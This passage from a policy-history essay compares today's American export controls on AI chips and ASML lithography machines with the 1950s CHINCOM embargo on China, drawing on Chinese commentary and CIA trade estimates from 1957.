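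That argument partly applies to AI chips. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that smugglers took $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China during the second Trump administration. Chinese buyers have also used shell companies and rented computing power from cloud providers. Galeev and Sastry add in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that TSMC may have made millions of restricted AI chips for Huawei.

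Smuggling is less of a threat to controls on lithography machines than to controls on chips. A smuggler can carry chips in a shoebox, but an advanced lithography machine is massive and depends on its maker for maintenance and software updates. China is more likely to replace these machines with its own. Huawei is building a research centre for chipmaking equipment with 30,000 employees, many of them recruited from ASML and its competitors. If China succeeds, the restriction will no longer be justified under the sponsors' test, which is whether China can build the equipment itself.

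### Exceptions that erode the rule

The Biden administration's waivers for TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are today's nearest equivalent to the exceptions that weakened CHINCOM's lists. The waivers let the companies send restricted technology, short of the most advanced, to their own factories in China. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that Washington put the coalition's unity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

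The waivers differ from the old exceptions because foreign firms now need Washington's permission, so Washington can decide how far the controls are weakened. In the 1950s, allied governments argued for their own exceptions in Paris, and the United States struggled to hold them back.

CoCom's later history is less reassuring. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions for its own firms, other members followed, and the total reached thousands a year. The US decision to allow H20 sales to China again resembles that period more than CHINCOM.

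### Willingness to punish allies

The Eisenhower administration considered sanctions in 1957 but decided against them. It did not try to control goods made in Britain either. Lind and Mastanduno date the foreign direct product rule to 1959, two years after the British decision.

They describe a closer precedent from the 1980s for the MATCH Act. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign firms. European companies were then working on a pipeline with the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

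ASML would probably find defiance harder, because it needs American technology to build its machines. Since 2023 the Dutch government has complained and then tightened its controls, which also suggests that the threat works. But the government made that decision itself, and the MATCH Act would make tightening harder to present as a Dutch choice.

The bill would also limit the administration's discretion. Eisenhower could let the matter drop because he was free not to use the penalties available to him. Supporters and the trade press both say the MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to act once the deadline passes. Sjoerdsma's plan to ask for non-enforcement therefore depends on a president withholding penalties, as Eisenhower did, under a law written to prevent that.

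### Where the comparison breaks down

The original differential required two targets, one controlled more strictly than the other. If Russia faces chip controls at least as strict as China's, allies can't complain that it is illogical to restrict China more than Russia. Illogic was the most effective complaint that British MPs of both parties made about the original differential.

The MATCH Act dispute is closer to the other gap of the 1950s, between American controls and the looser ones the allies applied. That gap lasted until 1971, and Washington tolerated it for most of that time. In 1957 Britain dropped a restriction it had been applying, whereas the Dutch are refusing to adopt stricter controls and say they will keep the ones they have. To defect as Britain did, they would have to repeal their controls on ASML's advanced machines, which neither Jetten nor his ministers have proposed.

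Another difference from 1957 is that Washington has relaxed its own controls. Dulles had hoped to use the China controls as a bargaining counter, but the United States kept its total embargo while its allies loosened theirs. In 2025 Washington did relax its chip controls in exchange for something, apparently minerals. An ally asked to give up machine sales can now point to the chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell. The sponsors can reasonably answer that a machine can go on producing chips for years, but that is an awkward argument to make to a parliament.

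### What analysts take from the precedent

Gray's is the only one of the three Western accounts that argues mainly from CHINCOM. He concludes that the United States should set more modest objectives and expect less unity from its allies. In his view, Japan accepted American demands in 1952 because it depended on the United States in ways that allies no longer do, and Washington has since used up its leverage on disputes such as the one over Greenland. His argument is persuasive about alliances in general but weaker for chipmaking equipment, where dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage it did not have over British tractors.

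Lind and Mastanduno rely on CoCom as a whole and mention CHINCOM only in passing. They expect the controls to keep growing, to leak and to divide the allies. They think conditions are worse than in the Cold War in every respect except that the United States and its friends dominate the technology. They advise against a formal successor to CoCom because it would force governments to choose between Washington and Beijing.

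Galeev and Sastry also rely on CoCom, and treat CHINCOM as a different kind of policy, a punitive response to the Korean War. They are more favourable to CoCom, which they say worked "for all intents and purposes" despite poor enforcement. They want stronger multilateral institutions and better ways to track chips, such as a registry, though they too expect less from controls today.

Others are more hopeful. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, whose proposal Lind and Mastanduno discuss, argue that the allies' joint response to the invasion of Ukraine made possible a new regime, "CoCom's daughter". FDD Action expects a deadline backed by American jurisdiction to close the gap. Neither argument depends on CHINCOM, and the Netherlands has tightened its controls since 2023, which gives both some support.

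Lind and Mastanduno's own history is also somewhat encouraging. They write that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo and Washington generally deferred to its allies' wish to keep it narrow. That was the decade after the China differential ended. So Britain's defection did not ruin the wider system, and dropping a restriction that few allies believed in may even have helped it.

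## How Chinese commentators recall the embargo, and what the trade figures show

A sample of recent Chinese writing gives little support to Galeev and Sastry's claim that Chinese policy discussions, "guided by historical memory", tend to focus on CHINCOM. When officials, scholars and journalists discuss chip controls, most of them start the history decades after CHINCOM drew up its lists. It is hard to find one who mentions Britain's decision to drop the differential in 1957, though the story would seem to suit Beijing, since an American ally concluded that a special embargo on China made no sense. The evidence is thin, because a dozen or so texts cannot show what a whole policy community talks about, especially in private.

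### Official statements

China's Commerce Ministry, as reported, did not refer to an earlier embargo in either of two responses to American chip controls. On 17 November 2026 its spokesperson responded to new American rules on chip manufacturing and on renting computing power to Chinese firms. The spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). The ministry has used much the same language about the MATCH Act, according to Guancha's news report *荷兰罕见硬气* (2026).

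The Foreign Ministry published a long catalogue of American misdeeds, *America's Coercive Diplomacy and Its Harm*, in 2023. In its chapter on the American record, the ministry goes back to the 1962 embargo on Cuba and accuses Washington of crippling Japan's chip industry with a 1986 trade agreement. But its account of measures against China starts with the tariffs of July 2018. The ministry argues that American coercion is a lasting habit that harms even allies, and the embargo on China from 1950 to 1971 would have been an obvious example. The ministry may have left it out to avoid raising the subject of the Korean War.

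### Blockade and self-reliance

State media and popular writers most often say that restrictions force China to make things for itself. They use the word "blockade", as Chinese planners did in 1950, but they have later events in mind.

Xinhua's *谁说中国人造不出自己的芯片？* ("Who said the Chinese couldn't make their own chips?", 2026) marks the anniversary of a processor that Chinese engineers first ran in August 2002. It traces the technology blockade to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 1990s export control agreement that replaced CoCom, so its account begins at about the time CoCom ended.

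In *美国人万万没想到，对中国芯片出口限制却适得其反*, the financial columnist Qiu Lin (2026) dates the American blockade later still, from the beginning of this century, and says history proves that it cannot stop Chinese innovation. His examples are aviation, telecommunications and the internet. He also reports that China made 28.5 per cent of the chips it needed in the first quarter of 2026, up 4.2 percentage points in a year. He gives no source for the figure. If it is right, China still buys more than two thirds of its chips from abroad.

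Academics make the same argument in more economic terms. Wang Yong of Peking University wrote in *限制中国，却让“美国卡住了美国”* (Global Times, 2026) that broad controls on chipmaking equipment encourage Chinese firms to buy from domestic suppliers, while American toolmakers lose the sales that pay for their research. His colleague Lu, in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, treats self-reliance as a policy Beijing has to pursue. He wants the government to encourage Chinese chip firms to trade with one another, and thinks the American controls will make that easier.

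### Allies who pay the bill

Chinese reactions to the MATCH Act dispute focus on the burden on America's allies. Wang Runlian, who writes popular commentary on technology, complained in *为了卖光刻机，荷兰这次不忍了？* (2026) that Washington expects its allies to do the work but gives them none of the reward. The history in the article goes back only to 2018, when the Dutch government licensed ASML to send China one of its extreme ultraviolet machines. American parts made up less than 25 per cent of the machine's value, so Washington could not block the sale under its own rules. It lobbied the Dutch prime minister instead, and in 2019 his government let the licence lapse.

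Wang Runlian concludes that the United States will struggle to maintain for long an arrangement that sacrifices its allies' interests. This is close to the lesson of 1957, though the article does not mention that year. Wang also says that the Netherlands can choose how to cooperate with Washington but can hardly refuse altogether.

The scholars whom state media quote are similarly cautious. In June Jian Junbo of Fudan University told Li (2026), in *美法案迫使盟友限制对华出口，荷兰不满*, that the Dutch agreed with Washington about the most advanced equipment but disagreed about older machines and servicing. He expected the Dutch to have less room for manoeuvre in future. In December his Fudan colleague Xin Qiang told Chen that American pressure was eroding trust, but that European governments "don't want to offend the US". Ma Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said Washington wanted its allies to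 bear part of the burden of its rivalry with China. None of the three predicted that an ally would abandon its existing controls, as Britain did.

### Scholars who use the Cold War

Some Chinese academics look to the Cold War for guidance on chips. Pan and Xie (2023), in *网络性权力与美国主导的多边出口管制合作*, point out that allies repeatedly refused to cooperate with American export controls even when they shared Washington's view of the Soviet threat. They argue that cooperation depends on how heavily an ally relies on American technology in the relevant industry and how freely Washington can exploit that reliance.

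Their Cold War cases come from the 1980s. European companies could defy the American embargo on the Soviet gas pipeline partly because they already had some of the American turbine parts and could look elsewhere for more. They had no good substitutes in electronics. Ericsson gave up a Soviet-bloc order for telephone exchanges in 1984 because it needed American parts and wanted to sell in the American market. The French firm Thomson depended less on that market, so it avoided American parts and fulfilled its contract. On this reasoning, the Dutch position today looks more like Ericsson's than like Britain's in 1957.

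Pan and Xie cite a 2003 article by Guo Youxin on the quarrel between Britain and the United States over trade controls on China in the 1950s. Other Chinese historians have written about the embargo as history, including Wang Yonghua in *博奕與制衡* (2006), a study of Hong Kong. Chinese writers on chips could draw on this work, but they mostly make their case without it.

Yao Yu, a historian at East China Normal University, applies this history to the present. In *美國的經濟冷戰政策及其效果*, he judges that American economic pressure held back China and the Soviet Union in some periods but had no fundamental effect on how the Cold War ended. He counts the attitudes of Western Europe and Japan among the main limits on that pressure. Many people in Chinese politics, business and universities now say that the United States is waging a new "economic cold war", and they disagree about whether to fight back or keep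 a low profile. Yao warns against adopting the label hastily, because doing so would commit Beijing to treating the United States as a strategic enemy and might make it miss chances to respond flexibly. He draws almost the opposite conclusion from those who see only permanent American hostility.

### What Chinese planners did in 1950

China's planners did not respond to the original embargo with a programme of self-reliance. On 15 December 1950 the Central Committee of the CCP (1950) circulated a report by its economic commission on the American "blockade". China had $120–130 million in outstanding foreign orders, about half of them in dollars. Direct orders from the United States and Japan came to only $18 million. If both countries confiscated what they had shipped and froze the rest, China would lose a little more than that.

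The commission had anticipated the danger and had been buying heavily abroad since July, before China entered the Korean War. It had ordered about $200 million of goods, half of which had arrived. It now proposed to cancel orders in the United States and Japan, hurry deliveries from Western Europe and the sterling area, resell or reroute cargoes at sea, and move towards barter. It thought it could still secure European goods worth $60–80 million if they left quickly.

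The plan in the telegram relied on stockpiling and on other suppliers, though an emergency telegram is not where one would expect to find an industrial strategy. Chinese chip firms did much the same after the American controls of October 2022, when they stocked up before America's allies imposed their own.

### Trade before the differential ended

The best figures for the years just before the British decision come from a CIA memorandum of 17 June 1957, *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls*. The table gives China's recorded trade with non-communist countries in millions of dollars.

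| | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's imports | 273 | 321 | 408 |
| of which from CHINCOM members | 80 | 110 | 202 |
| China's exports | 298 | 423 | 535 |
| of which to CHINCOM members | 113 | 175 | 208 |

The analysts thought China also bought $50–76 million a year in unrecorded goods, mostly from CHINCOM countries. They called the 1956 figures preliminary.

The trade figures support the view that allies put trade first, and show that they did so before the formal break. CHINCOM members' recorded sales to China rose by about 150 per cent in two years, while non-members' sales hardly grew. In 1956 the members accounted for more than the whole increase in China's imports from the non-communist world. The CIA attributed this to their freer use of exceptions in the second half of the year, especially a procedure that let a government ship items on the China Special List and notify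 the committee afterwards, which gave Washington no chance to object in advance.

An account in which the allies simply deserted the United States for profit is incomplete. Seven of them, including Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, also objected in principle to treating China differently from the Soviet Union. The allies also did not all break with Washington together. By 23 May 1957 a majority of the committee, with American support, backed a compromise on the China list. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, and Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

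The same memorandum casts doubt on John Rankin's claim that China had around £100 million a year in surplus sterling to spend. The CIA estimated that China held about £100 million in sterling in total at the end of 1955, and that this had halved during 1956. China's recorded trade surplus with all non-communist countries in 1956 was $127 million, or about £45 million. Rankin may have mistaken China's accumulated sterling for an annual surplus.

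### How much the differential cost China

The CIA also estimated how much more China could import each year if various controls went:

| Change | Possible annual gain to China |
|---|---|
| Allies cut their China controls to the Soviet-bloc level | $35 million |
| Allies also let their tankers carry refined oil to China | up to $30 million |
| The United States cuts its own controls to the same level | $75 million |
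| China responds by dropping its restrictions on trade with Japan | up to $50 million |

Together these make $190 million, the top of the agency's range, but that total depended on the United States relaxing its controls, which it did not do until 1971. Without that, China could gain at most $115 million, and the end of the differential itself accounted for only $35 million, less than a tenth of what China already bought from non-communist countries.

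China would gain the $35 million mainly by paying less for goods it was already getting. It could ship cargoes such as crude oil on Western vessels instead of using costly overland routes, and stop paying premiums to smugglers. China had chosen to bear some of the existing cost by buying rubber at higher prices from countries outside CHINCOM to put pressure on the members. It withheld coal and iron ore from Japan for the same purpose, an early version of its current controls on minerals. The analysts did not expect relaxation to let China buy much that it could not already get through other countries.

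By the same estimates, the American embargo cost China more than twice as much as the differential, mainly because it closed a market for Chinese exports. China could buy nearly everything it needed from other countries, but it had sold the United States goods worth $150 million in 1950, many of them handicrafts and raw materials such as tung oil and hog bristles. American trade with China fell from $191 million that year to $25 million in 1952 and then to almost nothing. These figures fit the Chinese view of American policy as persistently hostile, at least until 1971. The embargo, the costlier of the two restrictions, remained in place after the differential ended in 1957.

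Ending the differential did not guarantee British firms orders either. On 4 June 1957 the Board of Trade told the UK Parliament (1957) that it was up to businessmen to follow up the new opportunities. Huang finds that American companies also saw too little opportunity in the China market to press hard for an end to the US embargo.

### Soviet help and the self-reliance story

These estimates leave out most of China's foreign trade, which in the 1950s was with the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union provided loans, thousands of advisers, and the designs and machinery for much of the heavy industry in China's first five-year plan, from 1953 to 1957. China industrialised quickly under the embargo, but it used a great deal of foreign technology to do so. Those years are therefore not a precedent for making advanced chips without foreign help, and China now has no ally that can supply the most advanced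 lithography machines.

The Cold War historian Shu Guang Zhang examines how the embargo affected Chinese domestic policy and the alliance with Moscow between 1949 and 1963 in *Economic Cold War* (2001). He argues that the embargo made China more dependent on the Soviet Union, and that this dependence came to strain the alliance. If he is right, the embargo worked roughly as Eisenhower's advisers had hoped.

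The $35 million estimate makes it unlikely that the differential caused the Sino-Soviet split by itself. The American embargo and the loss of Western credit are more likely causes, and the two governments also quarrelled over ideology, military cooperation and policy towards the United States. It is hard to say how much any trade restriction contributed to the split.

The effect of the British decision is just as hard to measure by comparing China's trade before and after 1957. Poor harvests and planning failures were already reducing what China could export that year, according to the CIA, and Moscow had eased the strain by letting China postpone some deliveries. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, began in 1958 and ended in famine. The famine led China to buy large amounts of Canadian and Australian grain from 1961, but CHINCOM had never embargoed grain.

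The Soviet Union had also withdrawn its specialists in the summer of 1960, leaving Chinese engineers to finish many of the plants themselves. The self-reliance story fits this period much better than the early 1950s. But the supplier that cut China off in 1960 was its main ally, and the CHINCOM countries had dropped their special controls three years earlier.
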